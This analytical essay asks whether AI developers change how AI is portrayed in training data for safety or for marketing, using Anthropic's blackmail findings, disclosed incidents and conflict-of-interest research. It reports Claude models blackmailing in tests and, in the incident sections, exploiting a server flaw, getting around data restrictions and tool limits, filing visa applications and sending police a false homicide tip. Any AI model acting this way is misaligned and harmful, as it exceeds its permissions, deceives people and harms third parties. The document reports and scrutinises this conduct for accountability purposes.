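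The Decoder reports that Anthropic's team also accidentally omitted a dataset from Opus 4's training that was meant to stop the model from following harmful instructions. That was a different problem from blackmail, so it doesn't compete with the explanation about stories. It does show that Anthropic was willing to admit an ordinary mistake.

The ablations are most informative about motive where they show what the team was selecting for. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of constitution document, including some which claimed that an AI that follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in others. They judged each kind by how well the model knew the constitution and how often it misbehaved. The best kinds imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The team also found that putting an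 instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers during training reduced misconduct further, a technique that a marketing department would have had no reason to request.

The developer reported that the ethical advice conversations worked. This is some evidence that the stories were not its main aim, since a company that wanted a scientific excuse for flattering fiction would have had a good reason to leave that result out.

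The held-out evaluation step is more complicated because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test, and Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Claude Haiku 4.5 had too. Thubron (2026) reports in the TechSpot article *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that, according to Anthropic, none of its models has resorted to blackmail in testing since Haiku 4.5. So the clean record begins with a model that had trained on scenarios close to the test, and Anthropic introduced the documents and stories one model later. A careful reader of the technical post can work this out, but most readers of the news would credit the stories for it.

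Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, have no systematic evidence about larger ones, and don't fully understand why documents work better than chat. They also say that Claude Opus 4.5's zero score on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. That caution proved justified in July 2026, when Anthropic published case studies of other misconduct by AI agents, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

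We don't yet know whether Anthropic would stop adding documents once they no longer helped. Blackmail was still falling at 350 million tokens of documents, the most the team tried. The process Kutasov and colleagues describe ends with applying a fix to a large training run and monitoring the result, and it has no rule for removing the text later. Claude already scores zero on the blackmail tests, so they can't show whether more documents help. A developer could make the monitoring informative by announcing in advance which result would lead it to remove the stories, but no developer appears to have done so.

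Apart from Apollo's tests, almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company wrote the documents, trained the models, ran the evaluations and chose what to publish, and outsiders can't retrain Claude to check.

If the figures are accurate, they are good evidence against pretext, because the team evidently cared whether the text reduced misconduct. They don't show that the company would have added the text without a commercial gain, because customers don't want a model that blackmails people either. The steps can show whether a developer wants its model to behave well or just wants good publicity, but not whether it wants good behavior for its own sake or because customers do.

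### How people received the explanation

Anthropic announced its findings on X on 8 May 2026. The Indian Express quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The company added that its post-training "wasn't making it worse—but it also wasn't making it better".

Most of the reaction was to the part about the internet. A typical headline was Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Thubron called the explanation an excuse and summed it up as "so it's our fault". Elon Musk replied to the post with "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, then added "Maybe me too." The sharpest criticism came from Futurism's writer, who pointed out that avoiding traps like this is Anthropic's job and asked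 why the company couldn't take responsibility instead of blaming everything humanity had written.

The best reply is that Anthropic also blamed its own work in the same announcement. The Indian Express quotes it as saying that post-training "was failing to sufficiently discourage" the behaviour. Naming a cause is also different from shifting responsibility. A restaurant that traces food poisoning to a supplier's lettuce is still responsible for serving it, and customers would be right to complain if it kept quiet about the lettuce.

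The critics still have a point that Anthropic overstated its claim. Its experiments showed that adding stories about good AIs reduced misconduct, but not that stories about evil ones had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they didn't train a model without the sinister text to test this. The announcement on X included "we believe", but calling such text the "original source" made the idea sound more settled than it was.

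News reports also made the success sound tidier. Both The Indian Express and Thubron report blackmail rates of up to 96 percent in the earlier tests and say that Anthropic has completely eliminated blackmail. A reader could easily conclude that the stories brought the rate from 96 percent to zero. The drop was much smaller in the experiment that tested documents and stories together.

The reception matters because the explanation suits the industry. If warnings about dangerous AI make AI dangerous, a developer has a respectable reason to filter its critics out of the training data, and people may start to treat the critics as the problem. Musk was joking, but The Indian Express opened its report by saying that AI doomerism was now making AI spiral as well as humans. There is no sign that Anthropic used the explanation to justify removing criticism of itself. A developer that did would need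 much better evidence, since the published experiments only added text.

### Admissions that cost something

Courts tend to believe a statement more readily when it damages the person who made it, because people rarely invent facts that hurt them. Likewise, a developer's admission is probably true if it hurts its finances or reputation, and a developer with a record of such admissions deserves more trust when it explains why it changed its training data.

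Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is a good recent test. It describes things Claude had done on other people's websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tools. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

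The rest came from the people affected. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department official, one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form. Philadelphia police said that Claude had sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", though the page described no suspect.

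The disclosure drew official criticism. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and said that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic could probably have stayed silent about the tip and the visa applications. The police system had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on, and the State Department hadn't processed any of the applications, so it's hard to see who else would have traced them to Claude. The agencies knew because Anthropic told them, which makes the report better evidence of candour than a confession made when journalists already have the story.

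Anthropic was under more pressure when it reported its earlier hacking incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real organisations because it believed they were part of a simulation.

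In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and it admitted that its testing before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. When the team recreated the worst incident as a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

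Anthropic searched the training data of its production models back to Claude 4 for the source of the biased reasoning and reported that it couldn't find a single root cause. This is the most interesting part for the question of motive, because Anthropic has a habit of blaming the internet and could have blamed science fiction again, but didn't.

These admissions are limited evidence because they are about incidents, and other people and pressures could have influenced the decision to add stories to the training data. The company also decides what to admit. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert interviewed by Reuters who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed.

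### Whether candour is also marketing

A cynic can answer that Anthropic uses honesty as a selling point. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company told investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company" in a filing that also warned of existential risk. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic presents its share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. Safety is already part of its appeal to customers, so on this reading each admission also promotes the company.

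This suspicion is reasonable for some disclosures. Futurism's example, Anthropic's claim about the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, is both a warning and an advertisement for the model. The false homicide tip is different because it makes Claude look unreliable, which doesn't help sell it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, apparently filled in a police form because it took the page for an exercise.

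Disclosing real incidents can also create legal risk. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, and that AI companies which use such incidents for marketing and fundraising "are playing with fire". Prosecutors in many countries, including the United States, have more discretion than he suggests, and he doesn't name a company that has used incidents this way. But if the risk is even moderate, it makes advertising a less likely motive for admitting to break-ins.

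A disclosure is hard to explain as marketing if it makes the product look worse at the job customers buy it for and the company could have kept it quiet. Research on ordinary products meets this standard more often than research on catastrophes. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that AI companies have economic reasons not to study or publicise findings that could hurt sales. They collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. Only 4 percent of the company papers covered topics such as persuasion, misinformation, invented facts, or medical and financial use.

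The figure for the universities was only 6 percent, though, so commercial interest can't be the main reason for the gap. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies report some of their least flattering findings. The figures support the modest conclusion that a company that publishes this kind of result is doing something unusual.

A developer that curates how AI is portrayed could make several disclosures against its own interests. It could report that the added text made its model overrate AI products, and by how much. It could announce that it had removed the stories after they failed a held-out evaluation. It could also report in each system card how much more leniently its model treats the developer than its rivals. None of these disclosures would frighten anyone, so none would help the developer raise money. Publishing any one of them would give outsiders better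 evidence of its motives than repeated warnings about extinction.

### Promises about the maker's own interests

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have made public promises that outsiders can hold them to. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic lets Claude consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could do to the company, but otherwise tells it to give Anthropic's interests no "special weight" when it informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to treat earning revenue or selling upgrades for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

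The promises alone are weak evidence of motive because they are easy to make, but they define what counts as a breach. The constitution means Anthropic can't excuse a little loyalty from Claude as natural without contradicting itself. An outsider can send Claude the same request twice, changing only the company's name, and any consistent difference between the responses is a failure by Anthropic's own standard. If earlier tests were right that Claude leans toward Anthropic, Claude already falls short of the promise.

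But a model can break a promise that its developer meant to keep, so the developer's response is more informative. A sincere developer would want to repeat the test, look for the cause and report the same measure for its next model, so that others could see whether the gap had shrunk. A developer that ignored the result for a year and then quietly weakened the promise would look much worse. Both documents are public, so outsiders can compare the versions.

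The clearest breach would be in the data itself. For example, a generated article in which Claude steers a customer away from a rival's better product would contradict both the promise and Anthropic's ban on generated documents in which Claude acts against the constitution. One such article could be a generator error, but it's hard to think of a safety reason for thousands of them.

### Records that could reveal reasons

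The most useful facts are who asked for the added text, who approved it, when, and how they planned to judge it. Suppose a court ordered Birch, the invented company whose added text included praise of its own products, to hand over the request that started the work. If the communications team made the request in March, with the model's warmth toward Birch as the measure of success, and the first safety test dates from June, the safety explanation is doubtful. If a safety researcher made it the week after a failed test, with the misconduct rate as the measure, Birch has a good defence.

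Lawsuits can bring out facts like these. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta over its use of pirated books as training data, and in January 2025 the court unsealed some of the company's internal documents. One recorded that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen, a pirate library, after the question had gone up to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. The authors got this document because their copyright claim made the origin of the data relevant. It's less obvious who could sue over stories that portray AI favorably. Customers or investors could try if a developer had described the stories as a safety measure and they could show that they had relied on that description, but no such case has come to light.

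Government inquiries are a more likely route. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can act against companies that deceive consumers, which would include a developer that made a safety claim it knew to be false. It usually keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case or reaches a settlement. There is no public sign that it has asked how developers choose training text about AI.

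The Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, wants companies to report incidents involving their models. Curi and colleagues note that it hasn't said how it would enforce this. A change to the training data isn't an incident, so a developer could comply fully without telling the Force anything about the stories in that data.

Securities filings show incentives in a company's own words. When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it listed several dangers to its image besides the business risk of an industry-wide backlash. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand and financial results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the risks also include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

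The filing is poor evidence of candour, because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. It is also no evidence of why Anthropic chose any particular text. But it does help in interpreting other records. A company that officially regards safety failures as a threat to its brand will naturally mention the brand in internal memos about safety, so a memo that mentions both shouldn't count as proof of pretext.

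Staff can explain what the files leave out, but current employees usually speak with their employer's approval. Amanda Askell, who is in charge of shaping Claude's character, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* that the constitution should help Claude behave responsibly in new situations. That is consistent with a safety motive, but a company would also want her to say it. Her position is more informative, since it suggests that the person responsible for Claude's character is on the technical staff. The author list of *Teaching Claude Why* is similar evidence, since it includes Askell and well-known safety researchers such as Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger. But the people who did the research may not be the ones who approved the data for released models.

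Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could become a useful precedent. For the hacking incidents, METR gets access to transcripts beyond the period in question and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks. A similar agreement about training data could let an independent group read planning documents and interview the people who ordered the stories, without publishing anything that would help competitors. METR is currently investigating why Claude attacked real systems, so it may never examine the motives for curating training data.

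As of late October 2026, no public material from lawsuits, government inquiries, filings or staff accounts explains why any developer changed how AI is portrayed in its training data. Hardly anyone with the power to demand records of these decisions seems to have asked for them, so the lack of a public explanation is not evidence of innocence.

Kutasov and colleagues published the instructions that Anthropic gave Claude for writing the constitution documents, and these are the closest thing to an internal record. People write instructions like these to get work done, so they are better evidence of a goal than a press release is. The stated aim is to produce the sort of text that a model well aligned with the constitution would have read in pretraining. Claude must not invent facts about the world or attribute statements to people with credentials, and it may write documents that criticise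 the constitution. The published instructions include no request for praise of Anthropic's products or for optimism about AI. But the company chose which instructions to publish, and left out the prompt for the first step to save space.

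## Whether the motive matters, and where the tests fail

Outsiders rarely get the records that would show why a developer changed its training data. Before putting more effort into finding out, they should ask what difference the answer would make.

Suppose two companies, Cedar and Elm, add the same million documents to the same web text. The documents are like the news item about the hospital scheduler that left its error log alone. On a held-out evaluation, each company's model misbehaves in 12 percent of scenarios when trained with the documents and 20 percent when trained without them. Cedar's safety team asked for the documents, and the company would have added them even if they had cost it sales. Elm added them only because customers in a trial liked how the model talked about AI. Both companies say they did it for safety.

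Courts face the same puzzle. In *The Ends and Endings of Government-Motive Analysis*, Coenen (2023) asks why judges might treat two identically worded policies differently. For example, one town might ban leaflets to keep its pavements tidy, and another to get rid of flyers that criticise the town government.

### Reasons to ignore the motive

In his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, a two-part paper with Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates whether an act is permissible from what we should think of the person who does it. He holds that an act is permissible unless the reasons against it are decisive. He discusses Judith Thomson's case of a dying patient who wants the only drug that will relieve his pain, though it will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. That is a serious fault in the doctor, but it doesn't make it wrong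 to give the drug, and the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) calls what an agent's reasons reveal the "meaning" of the action. *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard's review of the book, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but we don't think any better of him.

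Suppose an engineer at Elm asks whether the company may add the documents. A sensible answer would consider how much the documents reduce misconduct, what they cost, and whether they could mislead anyone. It would be odd for the answer to depend on whether the engineer is thinking about sales. The first three considerations are the same at Cedar, so if Cedar may add the documents, Elm may too.

Lawyers also have practical objections. In a 1970 article, the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely discussed the usual complaints about judging laws by their motives, which Coenen lists as ascertainability, futility and disutility. All three apply to Elm. A regulator would struggle to find out why Elm added the documents. If it found out and ordered Elm to remove them, Elm could put them back a week later on a safety researcher's written advice. In the meantime, Elm's customers would be using a model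 that misbehaves in 20 percent of scenarios instead of 12 percent.

These arguments defend Elm's documents but not its public statement, which is false, while Cedar's identical statement is true. Scanlon allows that intentions can matter indirectly when people deal with each other on the assumption that they have certain intentions. If you tell a close friend your plans to run for office, and she secretly intends to run for the same post, she is wrong to let you go on talking. A hospital that chose Elm because it believed Elm put safety first would have a similar complaint, even though Cedar's model is no better.

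Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, objects that some acts can't be separated from their intentions. If I tell your friends a true and embarrassing story just to humiliate you, he thinks that intention is enough to explain why I acted wrongly. If Elm had added the documents to make nurses trust medical software more than they should, we could call that manipulation, and Cedar would not be guilty of it. That would be a good reason to blame Elm more. But a nurse who asks Cedar's model gets the same answers, so anyone who wants to protect her has to check both models.

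### Reasons to care about it

Scanlon accepts that intentions have what he calls predictive significance. If a survey next year showed that Elm's customers would prefer stories that only praise AI, Elm would probably replace its documents with praise, and Cedar would probably keep its own. Outsiders can't see this difference in this year's data, so knowing the motive is useful. It becomes less useful if both companies publish their data every year, because outsiders can then see what each company did.

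The motive also affects how far to trust claims that nobody can check. Suppose Cedar and Elm each run safety tests that their models have an even chance of passing. When its model fails, Cedar admits it 90 percent of the time and Elm 30 percent of the time. Otherwise they announce a pass. Out of 100 tests, Cedar announces 55 passes, of which 50 are real, so its announced passes are reliable 91 percent of the time. Elm announces 85 passes, of which 50 are real, so its announced passes are reliable 59 percent of the time. In this invented example, the same announcement deserves more trust from Cedar than from Elm. If outsiders can see the raw results, they don't need to rely on either company's word.

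Motive also matters, according to Coenen, because it can be evidence of effects that nobody has measured yet. Elm's motive was that it liked how its model talks about AI, so it would be sensible to test that model for flattery. If the test finds some, Cedar's model must have it too, because the two had the same training. Cedar's good motive doesn't protect its customers from the flattery.

Governments may also have a duty not to act for certain purposes, such as punishing their critics. Coenen treats this as a separate reason for courts to examine motives, but it hardly applies here, because companies are generally free to act for commercial reasons.

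Ely thought motive mattered for some kinds of official choice and not for others. Perry (1978), in *A Brief Comment on Motivation and Impact*, calls Ely's theory the first comprehensive one, though flawed, and argues that a court often has to know what a law was for before it can decide whether the law achieves enough to justify its drawbacks. Judging training data often requires knowing its purpose too. If the documents stopped reducing misconduct but customers still liked the model, Cedar would have failed and Elm would have succeeded. An outsider can avoid having to know the real motives by judging both companies against the aim they announced, which was safety.

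So the motive matters very little to whether the documents should stay in the data. It matters more for making predictions about the company and for judging claims nobody can verify, though better access to the facts would make it matter less in both cases.

### Sincere people with an interest

Asking a developer about its reasons helps only if its staff know what influenced them. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that people often don't.

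Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. They told half that they worked for the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the second. The effect is modest, and a related difference in how they valued the items was not statistically significant. But the jobs were imaginary, and the consent form had told the auditors that the study was about bias.

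In the next experiment, 112 people took part in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The agents first advised their clients, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts.

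The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, but each combination of role and pay had only nine or ten agents, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment all the agents got a fixed fee, and those working for the seller still gave valuations about $5 million higher than those working for the buyer. Working for someone seems to be enough to produce the bias, so it is only slightly reassuring that a safety researcher owns no shares in the company.

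*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes such biases to selective evaluation of information. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, people negotiating over a legal claim agreed less often if they learned which side they were on before reading the case rather than after. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but a substantially smaller effect.

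Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case seems to reduce self-serving bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a $100,000 claim from a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. On average, the plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than the defendants. When the researchers first asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. In the team's earlier research, telling people about the bias had no effect because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

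These were short exercises, mostly with students, and nobody has run them on people who choose training data. But the accounting problems were hard because the evidence didn't settle the answer, and the same is true of choosing training data. Researchers aren't sure what makes stories about good AIs work, so a team that likes how the stories make its model talk could easily conclude that the stories also make it safer.

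So a better question for a developer than "Why did you add this text?" is "What are the best reasons to think this text doesn't make your model safer?" The first question will get the reason that the staff believe. Private emails may contain the same reason, since the agents' private valuations were biased in the same direction as their public advice. The second question gets the staff to do what helped the students, and an outsider can judge whether the answer is specific. A company's statement that it is aware of its conflict of interest is little reassurance, since knowing about the bias didn't reduce it.

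The company can also have its reviewers compare models A and B and write down which one behaved better before they learn which had trained on the stories. This makes it harder for them to favor the result that suits the company.

### How the tests mislead

The signs of pretext, and the evidence from data, answers and conduct, are most useful when the developer hasn't prepared for them. A developer that has read about them can easily ask a safety researcher to sign the request before marketing does, run a small ablation, stick to one explanation, and train its model to treat company names evenly in the published test questions.

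Suppose outsiders check whether the paperwork shows that safety staff asked for the text. The table gives invented pass rates for sincere developers and for pretenders, whose safety explanation is false.

| | Sincere developers that pass | Pretenders that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of sincerity | Likelihood ratio of a fail, in favour of pretence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before developers know about the check | 80 percent | 30 percent | 2.7 | 3.5 |
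| After they know | 80 percent | 75 percent | 1.1 | 1.25 |

Once pretenders prepare for a test, a pass is nearly worthless as evidence of a developer's motive. Less obviously, so is a fail, because most of the developers that still fail are either sincere ones that didn't bother to prepare or pretenders that were just as disorganised.

Some tests are expensive to pass for a developer that only pretends to care about safety. Suppose Elm has added stories praising AI to its training data, and they bring in $40 million a year, while a reputation for caring about safety would bring in $60 million. If Elm can get that reputation only by deleting the stories, it will delete them even if it cares only about profit. Outsiders still won't know Elm's motive, but they will have got the stories removed, as they wanted. Once they stopped checking, Elm would have a strong financial reason to put the stories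 back.

Another problem is that a company can have several motives at once. Perry makes the same point about legislatures, where a group makes the decision. Suppose Elm adds text whenever two of three managers approve. The head of safety votes yes to reduce misconduct, the head of sales votes yes to please customers, and the head of engineering votes yes because the text is cheap. The text would still have gone in without the sales vote, so a court's same-decision test would clear the company. But it would also have gone in without the safety vote, so safety wasn't necessary either. Elm had no single motive, but an outsider who reads only one manager's emails will probably think it did.

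Sincere developers can also fail these tests through carelessness. A team in a hurry might ask a model for "positive stories about AI" and get thousands like the one about the clinic where everyone loves the new assistant. If nobody reads them, the data will fit the team's stated reason poorly, and the team will have overlooked better alternatives, such as ethical advice conversations. Both problems would look like signs of a pretext, even though they came from a vague prompt.

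An outsider can't reliably tell a safety motive from a commercial one by counting whom the mistakes help. Careless mistakes might be expected to hurt the company about as often as they help it, but people look harder for mistakes that hurt them. If the generated stories had made the company look bad, someone would have complained and the team would have fixed the prompt. Even at a sincere company, then, the mistakes that survive will tend to be flattering. One-sided errors show that the company's checking is biased, which is worth fixing, but not that anyone lied.

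Motives can also change after a company adopts a measure. Cedar might add its documents for safety and then keep them because customers like the result, long after better training has made them unnecessary. Elm might add its documents for sales and later decide that safety alone would be reason enough to keep them. Outsiders usually care more about why a company keeps a text than why it added it.

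Coenen argues that how long a finding of bad motive should count against a policy depends on why the motive mattered. If it was evidence of harmful effects, it should count until better evidence about those effects outweighs it. If it cast doubt on the officials' justifications, it should count for as long as the same officials are in charge and haven't produced a good reason. Both rules can apply to AI developers too. If an email from 2025 showed that Elm's sales team had ordered the documents, a sound ablation published in 2027 should largely replace the email as evidence about the documents' effects. The email should still affect how far outsiders trust the managers who gave the false explanation, if they are still there.

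### Measures that work whatever the motive

Some measures would make it less important to know the motive, because they would require a developer that cared only about sales to act much like one that cared about safety. Each of the three below has drawbacks.

Before training, the developer can announce which evaluation it will use, how large an improvement it expects, and what result would lead it to remove the text. Otherwise it can run many tests and report the best. If a text has no effect, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A sincere team could easily report that lucky result too, so announcing the tests in advance guards against wishful thinking as well as dishonesty.

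A test that the developer publishes in full could end up in training data. To avoid this, the developer could first publish only a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a question. It would then release the file with the results, so anyone could check that it was the original. The developer would have to write a new test each time, and it might have to announce that a feature its customers like does nothing for safety. It could also choose a test it knows is easy, unless an outside group writes the questions.

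The developer can publish ablations, which compare models trained with and without the curated text. Tice and colleagues released their models, data and evaluations, so readers can check the results without guessing why the team did the work. A commercial developer could limit the cost by adding the text only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, then repeating just that part without it. If the whole run cost $100 million, the second version would cost about $1 million plus another round of post-training. Repeating both versions a few times to rule out chance would cost several times more.

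The bigger drawback is probably that the ablation would show rivals a recipe that works, and might show customers that the safer version is slightly worse at its job. If the ablation also compared the two versions' opinions of AI, a tilt in AI's favour might dismay Cedar and please Elm, but readers would learn the same thing about the model from either company.

The developer can also commit to limits on which texts it may change. For example, it could promise never to remove a document for criticising the company, and never to add text that praises its products, criticises its rivals or discusses regulation. It could also cap the added text at 1 percent of the training data. Cedar would give up very little by promising this, because the safety case for its documents doesn't depend on any of those things, while Elm could no longer add the praise it might want next year.

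A ban on mentioning Claude or Anthropic would be too broad, because it would remove Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution, which have some of the better safety evidence behind them. A workable rule might let documents describe how a model should behave but not how good it is. Any such rule might one day forbid a text that a safety team wants, so the company could allow exceptions if it published each one with a reason.

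An auditor also needs access to the data to check that the developer keeps the promise. If the auditor reads 400 randomly chosen documents from the added text and finds no breach, the true share of breaches is probably below 0.75 percent. A million documents could still include up to about 7,500 that praise the company. Searching all the added text for the names of the company and its products would find most of those with little effort, but it would miss praise of AI in general.
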